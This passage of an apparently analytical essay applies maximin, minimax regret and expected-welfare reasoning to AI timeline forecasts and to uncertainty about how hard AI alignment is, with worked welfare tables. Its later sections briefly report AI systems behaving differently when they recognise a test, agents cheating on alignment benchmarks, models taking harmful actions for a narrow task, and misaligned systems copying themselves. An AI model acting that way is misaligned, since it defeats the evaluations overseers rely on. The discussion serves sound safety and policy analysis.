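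The axioms usually given for maximin or minimax regret do not always determine how much attention to give bad states. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm whose payoffs in a recession are always lower than its payoffs in a boom. A planner could then ignore either the recession or the boom and still satisfy the axioms. The axioms single out one rule only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap.

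Weighted regret makes it less important which states are on the list. Suppose the planner adds a state in which B yields 0, with weight w. The weighted regret from adopting B in that state is 0.5w, which exceeds the existing maximum of 0.3 only if w is above 0.6. Below that, adding the state doesn't affect the choice.

The weights can also lead the robot to gather less evidence. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is about 39 percent as probable if ten are broken as if only one is. The largest weighted regret from continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, so checking, at 4,999, is no longer worthwhile. Without weights, the robot would check even after hearing that the first 990 were intact.

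As data accumulate from a stable process, weighted regret approaches expected-welfare maximisation. It helps less when data are scarce. If every state starts with a weight of 1, a far-fetched state counts as much as any other until evidence lowers its weight. A planner could start with lower weights for such states, but would have to defend those weights, much as an expected-welfare planner has to defend probabilities. Weighted regret also remains menu-dependent.

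### Consistency or consequences

Savage accepted in 1954 that minimax regret could not identify the best option, since the best option should not change when an inferior one becomes available. But he said he knew of nobody who claimed it could. He regarded minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who reject personal probabilities or find their own too vague to use. He also thought it natural for a group's choice to depend on the available options. For example, a banquet committee about to order chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose was available.

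In *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) rejects the demand that a rule choose consistently across menus. He argues that a planner needs a reasonable choice from the available options and has no reason to care what the same rule would choose from another menu. He notes that Chernoff appealed to his own sense of what is reasonable and did not show that menu dependence lowers welfare. When nobody can put probabilities on the states, Manski thinks the only requirement everyone should accept is to avoid weakly dominated options.

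One of his examples shows that inconsistent choices can be useful. A farmer has three fields. Corn earns 2 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, soy does the reverse, and an empty field earns nothing. The farmer must choose between corn and soy in the first field, soy and nothing in the second, and corn and nothing in the third. Choosing corn, soy and nothing, in that order, seems irrational because it ranks corn above soy, soy above nothing, and nothing above corn. But it guarantees a total profit of 1, while every consistent set of choices earns nothing or loses money in at least one state. Maximin and minimax regret both allow the inconsistent plan and reject all the consistent ones.

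In the A, B and C example, switching from A to B loses 6 in state 1 and gains 5 in state 2. Without probabilities, nobody can say that the switch is a mistake. Manski's reply is therefore convincing when circumstances fix the menu, but less so when officials or lobbyists decide which policies to list, since they can exploit menu dependence. An agency could limit this by agreeing on the feasible policies before anyone calculates their regrets.

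Savage moved in the opposite direction from Manski. Even in 1954, he thought the minimax rule could sacrifice too much for a small improvement in the worst case. He discussed estimating an unknown proportion from a large sample. With 100,000 observations, the minimax estimate has an average squared error 0.6 percent lower than that of the ordinary sample proportion if the true value is 0.5, but almost three times as high if the true value is 0.9. Most people would prefer the ordinary estimate. Savage explained that they do not think the true value is likely enough to be very close to one half to justify using the minimax estimate.

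Savage's 1954 book promised to justify the standard methods of statistics, including minimax rules, in terms of personal probability. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, he called this promise rash and unfulfilled. He now considered personal probability the best key yet known to the valid uses of probability. A planner who uses personal probability maximises expected welfare and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, which avoids both menu reversals and abandoned plans.

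But consistency doesn't make the probabilities credible. With A, B and C available, someone 90 percent sure of state 1 would choose A, and someone 90 percent sure of state 2 would choose C. Both could satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and an agency couldn't use the axioms to decide between them.

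## What is evidence about AI timelines worth under each rule?

Governments and AI companies have to prepare for advanced AI without knowing when it will arrive. Evidence about the date can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on the planner's decision rule. In the main example below, a planner who uses minimax regret would give up 22.2 units of welfare for perfect evidence, and one who uses maximin would give up none. Changing one figure in the example makes the evidence valuable under maximin too.

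### How far the forecasts diverge

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but each forecaster defines the milestone differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compare the expectations of US adults with those of staff at the AI company Anthropic. RAND (2025) reviewed forecasts and trends in a paper on Europe's preparedness. *Broad Timelines*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives its author's estimate. The most recent forecast, which also has the shortest timeline, is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)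 model how much AI is speeding up AI research.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sacher and colleagues | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect it by 2030 |
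| RAND | AI matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| Forethought | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

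The dates in the last row make AGI seem closer than the experts expect, because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that only an 80 percent chance. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent.

Definitions explain part of the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

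Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

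However, good short-range forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of AGI, and individual forecasters keep changing their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and by November 2026 was back to 2027 for a similar milestone. A planner who uses maximin or minimax regret must list both early and late arrival as possible states, but doesn't have to decide which forecaster to believe.

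### A crash programme or gradual preparation

Suppose a government has one budget for making advanced AI safe. It can fund a crash programme that applies existing methods as fast as possible, fund gradual preparation that trains researchers and builds institutions, or split the money between them. Each programme's results are proportional to its share of the budget. The welfare figures are invented for illustration.

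| Use of the budget | Welfare if AI comes soon | Welfare if AI comes late | Lowest welfare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme only | 40 (regret 0) | 50 (regret 50) | 40 | 50 |
| Gradual preparation only | 0 (regret 40) | 100 (regret 0) | 0 | 40 |
| 44% crash, 56% gradual | 17.8 (regret 22.2) | 77.8 (regret 22.2) | 17.8 | 22.2 |

Under maximin, the planner funds only the crash programme, which guarantees welfare of at least 40. Perfect evidence about the date would let the planner switch to gradual preparation if AI were coming late, raising welfare in that case from 50 to 100. But if AI were coming soon, the planner would still get 40, so the evidence would not raise the guarantee and is worth nothing under maximin.

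Under minimax regret, the earlier formula for dividing a population gives the crash programme 40/(40 + 50), or 44 percent of the budget. The planner's regret is then at most 22.2, whenever AI arrives. Perfect evidence would remove that regret, so it is worth 22.2. If the planner could fund only one programme, they would choose gradual preparation under minimax regret, the opposite of the maximin choice, and the evidence would be worth 40.

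A planner who maximises expected welfare would fund only the crash programme if the probability of early arrival were above about 56 percent (five ninths), and only gradual preparation if it were below. At a probability of 20 percent, the planner would choose gradual preparation and value perfect evidence at 0.2 × 40 = 8. At 80 percent, the planner would choose the crash programme and value perfect evidence at 0.2 × 50 = 10. Planners with these two estimates would disagree about what to fund, but both would value evidence less than half as much as the minimax-regret planner does, because each is already fairly sure of the answer.

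### When maximin starts to value the evidence

Now suppose the crash programme yields 60 instead of 40 if AI comes soon. Its worst result is then 50, if AI comes late. A maximin planner can move 9 percent of the budget to gradual preparation and get 54.5 in both states. With perfect evidence the planner could guarantee 60, so the evidence is worth 5.5.

With the original figures, early arrival was the worst case whatever the planner funded, and the crash programme was already the best response to it. With the new figures, each programme does better than the other where the other does worst, which is what evidence needs to have any value under maximin. The effect grows as the crash programme improves:

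| Crash programme's welfare if AI comes soon | Crash share under maximin | Value of perfect evidence under maximin | Crash share under minimax regret | Value of perfect evidence under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0 | 44% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 60 | 91% | 5.5 | 55% | 27.3 |
| 80 | 77% | 18.5 | 62% | 30.8 |
| 100 | 67% | 33.3 | 67% | 33.3 |

Under maximin, the planner gives the crash programme less money as it becomes more effective. A better programme needs a smaller share to raise welfare under early arrival to a given level, and the planner can use the rest to raise welfare under late arrival. Under minimax regret, the planner gives it more, because neglecting it would sacrifice more welfare if AI came soon. The two rules agree in the last row, where the best achievable welfare is 100 in both states.

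Under maximin, the value of timeline research therefore depends on how bad early arrival would be even with the right preparation. If a planner thinks early arrival with the right preparation would be worse than late arrival with the wrong preparation, they place no value on knowing the date. That is a strange reason to turn down the research, since knowing that AI will come late would still double welfare in the original example.

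### Forecasts that exclude no date

No available study can reveal the date for certain. Suppose instead that a forecast says either "soon" or "late", and has the same chance of being right in both states. With the original figures, the minimax-regret plan is to fund only gradual preparation after a forecast of "late", and to put nearly everything into the crash programme after a forecast of "soon":

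| Chance that the forecast is right | Crash share after "soon" | Largest regret | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91% | 18.2 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 95% | 9.5 | 12.7 |
| 90% | 98% | 4.9 | 17.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 22.2 |

With the original figures, all these forecasts are worth nothing to a maximin planner. If the crash programme instead yields 60 under early arrival, the 80 percent forecast is worth 3.1 to that planner.

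Nobody knows which row applies. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score forecasts of AGI because it has not arrived, and they cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Under minimax regret, a forecast is worth 4.0 if the planner can defend only the claim that it is at least 60 percent likely to be right, and nothing if it might be no better than a coin toss.

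The planner also has to act on the forecast as planned. The November update from Lifland and colleagues makes early arrival more plausible but does not rule out late arrival. A planner who reapplied minimax regret after reading it would therefore still give the crash programme 44 percent.

### Late evidence and spending that nobody can undo

If AGI has not arrived by 2035, the planner can rule out every earlier date, but much of the money may be gone by then. Forethought thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until events are upon us, when there will be time only for hurried responses.

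Suppose perfect evidence arrives after the government has spent half its budget. The first half is still exposed to a regret of 11.1, so the evidence is worth 11.1 instead of 22.2. This assumes the government can redirect the second half freely, which may not be true. A crash programme may create contracts and laws that are hard to cancel. Such a programme may also be impossible to expand quickly if it depends on specialists who take years to train.

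| What the planner can do once the evidence arrives | Crash share of the first half | Largest regret | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the crash share freely | 44% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Raise the crash share but not lower it | 29% | 14.3 | 7.9 |
| Lower the crash share but not raise it | 62% | 15.4 | 6.8 |

In the second row, the crash programme keeps whatever share of the money it gets at the start, even if AI turns out to be far off, so the planner starts small. In the third row, the planner starts large because a small programme could not grow in time. Irreversibility makes late evidence less valuable in both cases, but it favours waiting only in the second row.

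Proposals differ on which row is more realistic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to regulate transformative AI, and so cannot wait until it exists to start. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that developers need "anytime" safety measures that they can apply whenever necessary, alongside basic research that could take many years to pay off.

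### The case for a portfolio

Forethought argues that people should have *broad* AI timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and many of them are very unsure themselves. When Forethought made this argument, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that this would happen by then, and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

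Forethought recommends a portfolio of work aimed at different arrival dates for transformative AI. It wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared. It thinks people who already work on AI safety may instead undervalue slow projects, such as founding a research field. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80 percent of the expected value it would otherwise have.

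This calculation also leads to a split budget, but it uses probabilities, so it is an expected-welfare argument. In the worked example, a planner who assigns a 20 percent probability to early arrival would get expected welfare of 80 from gradual preparation alone and 65.8 from the minimax-regret split. That planner would split the budget only if each programme had diminishing returns, which is plausible for real research but not part of the example.

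### Actions that help on every timeline

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related argument in *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025), published in his newsletter, Import AI. He lists policies that he calls "no regret" actions because they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They include independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at leading AI developers.

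"No regret" here means only that an action is useful on every timeline, so its regret can still be above zero. Suppose the government could spend its whole budget on economic monitoring, which yields 10 if AI comes soon and 20 if it comes late. Monitoring helps in both states, but its regret is 30 if AI comes soon and 80 if it comes late, and its largest regret exceeds that of either original programme.

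Clark's label fits better if the action is cheap and doesn't compete with anything else. Adding monitoring to the plan then weakly dominates leaving it out. Maximin, minimax regret and expected welfare all permit it whatever the timeline, so timeline evidence has no bearing on the choice. Some of Clark's examples may not qualify, though. More chips and electricity could bring powerful AI sooner, which is a drawback to anyone who thinks the world is unprepared.

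Clark himself says that these actions would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He then lists "regretful actions" that make sense only on short timelines:

- extreme security at AI companies, which would make staff miserable and slow progress
- mandatory testing of models before release, which would add friction and could provoke a backlash
- public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI, which could discredit the warnings if the danger didn't materialise

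These are much closer to the crash programme, because each has a real downside if AI comes late. Timeline evidence could change the decision here, but Clark doesn't calculate any regrets or propose a rule for choosing.

Anthropic's chief executive has since endorsed one of them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that the company had focused on policies that preserve options, such as transparency laws. He now considers these inadequate and calls for mandatory third-party testing, with government power to block dangerous models. He expects powerful AI if current trends continue for another year or two, but he puts more stress on the serious cybersecurity risks that an Anthropic model had shown. Those risks make testing useful even if more powerful AI is decades away. A planner may therefore learn more from studying what current models can do than from better forecasts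 of when later ones will arrive.

### Planning under deep uncertainty

Analysts use the term *deep uncertainty* when people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) applies this definition to AI and notes that planning methods for such cases look for robust options rather than a single optimum. One of them, robust decision making, tests a strategy against many possible futures to find those in which it fails. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the method's purpose as producing better decisions instead of better predictions.

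*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using the method for AI governance. A think tank or consultancy would build a computer model that generates tens of thousands of futures, which vary in geopolitics, chip supply and government action. Analysts would test each policy against all of them and identify the groups of futures in which it fails. They would then choose *signposts*, observable events that signal that an organisation should switch to a plan it has already prepared.

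The proposal concedes that if governments and companies keep information secret for as long as possible, outsiders may see a signpost only when they already need to act. It also warns that if several think tanks build on one model, they may all make the same mistake.

Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for US policymakers. For example, they say planners should revise their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They consider automation of AI research the best warning of rapid progress. Companies can measure it most easily, but competition gives them reasons not to share the results.

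Other proposals look for policies that suit many futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* tests options for Europe against several AI scenarios and combines the options into a portfolio that includes, for example, a unified EU capital market. Bullock (2026), who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Christoph Winter, wants governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate advanced AI if it arrives.

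None of these proposals chooses policies by minimax regret. Robust decision making can use regret to measure how a strategy performs, but its usual test is whether the strategy does well enough in most futures. In the worked example, a planner who wanted welfare of at least 30 no matter when AI arrived would have to give the crash programme at least 75 percent of the budget. The minimax-regret share of 44 percent falls short because it yields only 17.8 if AI comes soon. If the standard were 15, any crash share of 37.5 percent or more would meet it. The planner has to choose the standard, and timeline evidence has no value to a planner whose budget already meets it.

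Sarma and colleagues come closer to maximin when they suggest that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. The crash programme still works if AI comes late, but it yields 50 when gradual preparation would have yielded 100. Whether it is sensible to plan for the hardest case depends on the size of that gap, which a comparison of regrets would show.

A more basic objection to all these methods, including minimax regret, is that forecasts and policies both affect the arrival date, which the worked example treats as beyond the planner's influence. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that they may also prompt governments to regulate. A planner can partly address this by defining the state as the date AI would arrive if nobody slowed it down, and counting any slowdown as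 a result of the policy. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made a similar change, specifying that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government considering a slowdown would also need to estimate how much time each policy would gain.

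## What is evidence about the difficulty of AI alignment worth under each rule?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Nobody knows how hard it will be. If it is very hard, going ahead with an advanced system could be catastrophic, and a planner who takes that possibility seriously will often hold back under both maximin and minimax regret. But the value of finding out how hard the problem is differs greatly between the two rules.

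### Holding back or proceeding

Suppose a developer must either hold back an advanced AI system or proceed with it, and alignment is either easy or hard. The welfare figures are purely an illustration:

| Plan | Welfare if alignment is easy | Welfare if alignment is hard | Lowest welfare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Proceed | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
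| Proceed only after passing an imperfect test | 9 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Proceed only if perfect evidence shows alignment is easy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the planner holds back, which guarantees 0. Evidence cannot raise that guarantee, because 0 is also the best anyone can achieve if alignment is hard. The planner therefore values any test at 0, and would ignore the imperfect one even if it were free.

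We assume for now that the planner must either proceed fully or hold back fully, without partial releases or coin tosses. Under minimax regret, the planner also holds back, since that risks a regret of 10 and proceeding risks 1,000. The regret of 10 is the welfare given up by holding back if alignment turns out to be easy. Perfect evidence would remove that regret, so it is worth 10 units of welfare.

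A system passes the imperfect test 90 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 0.5 percent of the time if it is hard. A planner who follows the test strictly proceeds after a pass and holds back after a failure. If alignment is easy, the planner wrongly holds back 10 percent of the time, for a regret of 0.1 × 10 = 1. If alignment is hard, the planner wrongly proceeds 0.5 percent of the time, for a regret of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The largest regret falls from 10 to 5, so the test is worth 5.

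The rate at which the test passes hard cases matters far more than the rate at which it fails easy ones. The test could fail half of all easy cases and still be worth 5. But if it passed 1 percent of hard cases, following it strictly would bring the largest regret back to 10, and the test would be worth nothing. A planner willing to randomize could still benefit from this weaker test, because proceeding after only about half of the passes, chosen at random, would cut the largest regret to 5.3.

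A planner who maximises expected welfare would proceed without evidence only if the probability of the hard case were below 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, this planner would hold back and would value perfect evidence at 9 and the imperfect test at 7.6. A planner 90 percent sure that alignment is hard would ignore the imperfect test, because a pass would lower the probability of the hard case only to about 5 percent, which is still too high to proceed.

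### A larger catastrophe does not make evidence worth more

In the example, the planner might forgo a benefit of 10 by holding back or suffer a loss of 1,000 by proceeding. Under minimax regret, evidence can be worth at most 10, the smaller of the two amounts. This is because the planner can already limit regret to 10 without evidence, by holding back, and evidence can at best reduce that regret to zero.

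The table shows what happens as the possible loss grows and the benefit stays at 10:

| Welfare from proceeding if alignment is hard | Choice without evidence under minimax regret | Value of perfect evidence | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Proceed | 5 | 4 |
| −100 | Hold back | 10 | 9 |
| −1,000 | Hold back | 10 | 5 |
| −2,000 | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| −1,000,000 | Hold back | 10 | 0 |

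Under maximin, the planner holds back in every row and values both kinds of evidence at 0. When the possible loss is vast, the planner therefore makes the same choice under both rules, but the value of perfect evidence still differs between them.

For a test with a fixed error rate, the disagreement also disappears as the possible loss grows. With a possible loss of a million, the test would have to pass fewer than one in 100,000 hard cases before a planner could gain anything by following it strictly. Under minimax regret, a larger catastrophe makes the planner demand better evidence without making the planner value that evidence more. The rule therefore does not support the argument that any evidence about alignment must be extremely valuable because the catastrophe would be so large.

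### A small release may not be a small risk

Manski's formula for dividing a population would give the new system to 10/1,010 of users, or about 1 percent, which would reduce the largest regret from 10 to 9.9. But the formula assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. If a misaligned system could copy itself or help someone build a weapon, releasing it to even 1 percent of users could risk the entire loss. The partial release would then yield 0.1 if alignment were easy and −1,000 if it were hard, so its largest regret would be 1,000, compared with 10 for holding back.

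In the example, a partial release helps only if it has less than a 1 percent chance of causing the whole loss when alignment is hard. If a release to 20 percent of users had a 0.5 percent chance of causing that loss, it would reduce the largest regret to 8. The planner would need good evidence for a figure that low.

A lottery with a 1 percent chance of proceeding in full would also lower the largest regret to 9.9, but few people would deliberately risk catastrophe for an improvement of 0.1.

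Developers already face a version of this problem when they use a new model internally without releasing it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers both internal and released models, catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least where the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. If that is right, restricting who can use a model may leave most of this risk in place.

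The pace of deployment is easier to divide. Suppose the planner waits for the imperfect test, and the delay reduces the benefit if alignment is easy. The largest regret stays at 5 until the delay has removed 44 percent of the benefit, because until then the worst case is still wrongly deciding to proceed. A developer could also release weaker systems first, provided that their failures would be small and reversible. This would produce evidence about stronger systems, but only to the extent that the weaker ones resemble them.

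### Dividing research between scenarios

Research effort can also be split. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company proposed a portfolio covering three scenarios:

- **Optimistic.** Existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, and advanced AI has very little chance of causing a catastrophe through safety failures.
- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
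- **Pessimistic.** Alignment is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced systems.

Anthropic aimed its research mainly at intermediate scenarios, where it expected to make the most difference. In a pessimistic scenario, its role would be to gather evidence that safety techniques could not work and to raise the alarm.

A planner using minimax regret would reason in a similar way. In this illustration, one programme develops safety methods and the other gathers evidence for a warning:

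| Use of the research budget | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods only | 100 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Warning evidence only | 100 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| 75% methods, 25% warning | 100 | 75 | 5 | 15 |

The optimistic scenario does not affect how the budget is split, since both programmes do equally well in it. Maximin puts the whole budget into the warning, because the pessimistic scenario is the worst whatever the planner funds. Learning which scenario is true would be worth 15 under minimax regret and nothing under maximin. Anthropic said that learning this was one of its top priorities, which fits minimax regret better, although Anthropic did not use either rule.

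Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose tests could recognise an intermediate scenario but could not tell an optimistic one from a pessimistic one. They would still be worth the full 15 for dividing the research budget, because the planner could fund safety methods in the intermediate scenario and the warning otherwise. But they would be worth nothing for deciding whether to proceed, because a result that fitted both extremes would not rule out the hard case.

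Safety research can produce better techniques as well as better evidence, and Anthropic listed both as goals. A maximin planner who doesn't value evidence may still value techniques. In the first example, a method that made proceeding yield 10 even if alignment were hard would raise the guarantee from 0 to 10, but one that only reduced the loss from 1,000 to 1 would leave it at 0.

Anthropic's current position relies more on judgments of likelihood. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low".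 It disclosed an internal model it had no plans to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems in the company's own models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

This is closer to expected-welfare reasoning than to either worst-case rule. With the stakes in the first example, "very unlikely" would have to mean less than about 1 percent to justify proceeding. In 2023, Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that this position is hard to reconcile with the strong optimism its leaders have since expressed about controlling AI.

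*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that people's opinions of Anthropic depend partly on how hard they think AI alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks great to people who believe the problems are difficult but that its methods could solve them, while things look grim for everyone to people who believe the problems are much harder than that.

### What safety tests can identify

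Safety tests show how a system behaves in conditions like those tested. Data on its behaviour elsewhere are missing, so the harm rate in actual use is only partially identified, like the recovery rate when an agency loses track of patients. Suppose 99 percent of a system's use resembles its tests, and it behaves harmfully in one in 10,000 test tasks. With no information about the other 1 percent, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.01 percent. More tests of the same kind would not narrow that range.

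Developers can narrow the range by assuming that a system behaves in use as it does in tests. This is like assuming that missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others, and it can fail for a similar reason, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment, along with the possibility that models' capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Test conditions can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation but had access to real systems.

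The same problem applies to the error rate of a safety test. The 0.5 percent figure in the first example is the share of hard cases that pass. Researchers cannot measure this on future systems, so they have to estimate it on existing ones, including some that they have deliberately made misaligned. Suppose a fraction u of hard cases is unlike anything they have studied, and all of those might pass. The pass rate could then be as high as

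0.005 × (1 − u) + u

This exceeds 1 percent once u is above about 0.5 percent. So if one hard case in 200 might be of an unfamiliar kind, the test has practically no value to a planner who must follow it strictly or not at all. The planner needs either data on new kinds of misalignment or a credible reason to think that those kinds would also fail the test, because better measurements on familiar cases would not solve the problem.

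Combining several kinds of evidence helps if they have different weaknesses. Anthropic bases its conclusion about undetected misalignment on four:

- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- a review of how it trained the current models
- direct assessments of those models

Suppose each of four pieces of evidence would look reassuring in 25 percent of hard cases. If their errors were independent, all four would look reassuring in only 0.4 percent of hard cases, which is low enough for the combined evidence to have value in the example. If a single blind spot made all four look reassuring in the same cases, the figure would be 25 percent, and the combined evidence would be worthless to a planner who followed it strictly.

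Outside review could reveal shared blind spots, but it depends on the reviewers' access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

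### Progress on failures that researchers can measure

AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five AI agents to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents proposed training methods and trained a small model with each one for about 30 minutes. They kept improving their scores on several benchmarks for up to 48 hours. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

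The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the researchers. The comparison favours the agents because only they could test and refine their methods.

These results make it more plausible that developers can fix failures once they know how to measure them. But Chen and colleagues say their benchmarks are only proxies for misalignment in actual use, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. New or rare failures may also have no benchmark for the agents to optimise.

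Suppose that alignment is hard because the dangerous failures are of this kind. The experiment would then give the same encouraging results whether alignment was easy or hard. By the argument given in the discussion of Parmigiani's theorem, it would have no value for deciding whether to proceed. It could still affect how developers divide their research. If AI agents can handle the measurable failures, people have more time to look for the others. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict new failures from earlier generations, and turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

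Automation could also make evidence less reliable. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could produce misleading arguments that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. In the example, more hard cases would pass. The risk is greatest for questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Benchmarks with fixed scoring reduce this risk, though Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts.

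In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) doubt that AI on its current path will overcome missing-data problems in general. They accept that AI's computational advances are remarkable and may continue, but see no sign that systems based on current machine learning will be better than people at finding credible assumptions about what is missing. They would regard success at this as evidence of superintelligence. They allow that a different form of AI may someday find a better approach to decisions under uncertainty, one that nobody can imagine now.

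### The case for maximin against catastrophe

If safety tests leave the hard case open, a planner may reasonably want a rule that concentrates on avoiding it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the case for maximin under ambiguity, which he calls Knightian uncertainty. He begins with three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. There are no reliable probabilities.
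2. The person choosing cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions, adding that the threat must be realistic. In one of his examples, the first option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, choosing the first for an extra $50 would be foolhardy.

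Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) applies maximin to AI. He argues that governments should regulate now instead of waiting until they can quantify the risk, because AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. He was replying to *AI Snake Oil*, which argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent probability to human extinction or a similar outcome. He thinks such estimates have some basis in past events, including cases of misaligned AI and the extinctions that humans have caused.

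This evidence supports caution but does not require maximin. In the first example, a planner who maximises expected welfare would also hold back at a probability of 10 percent, but would still give something up to get evidence.

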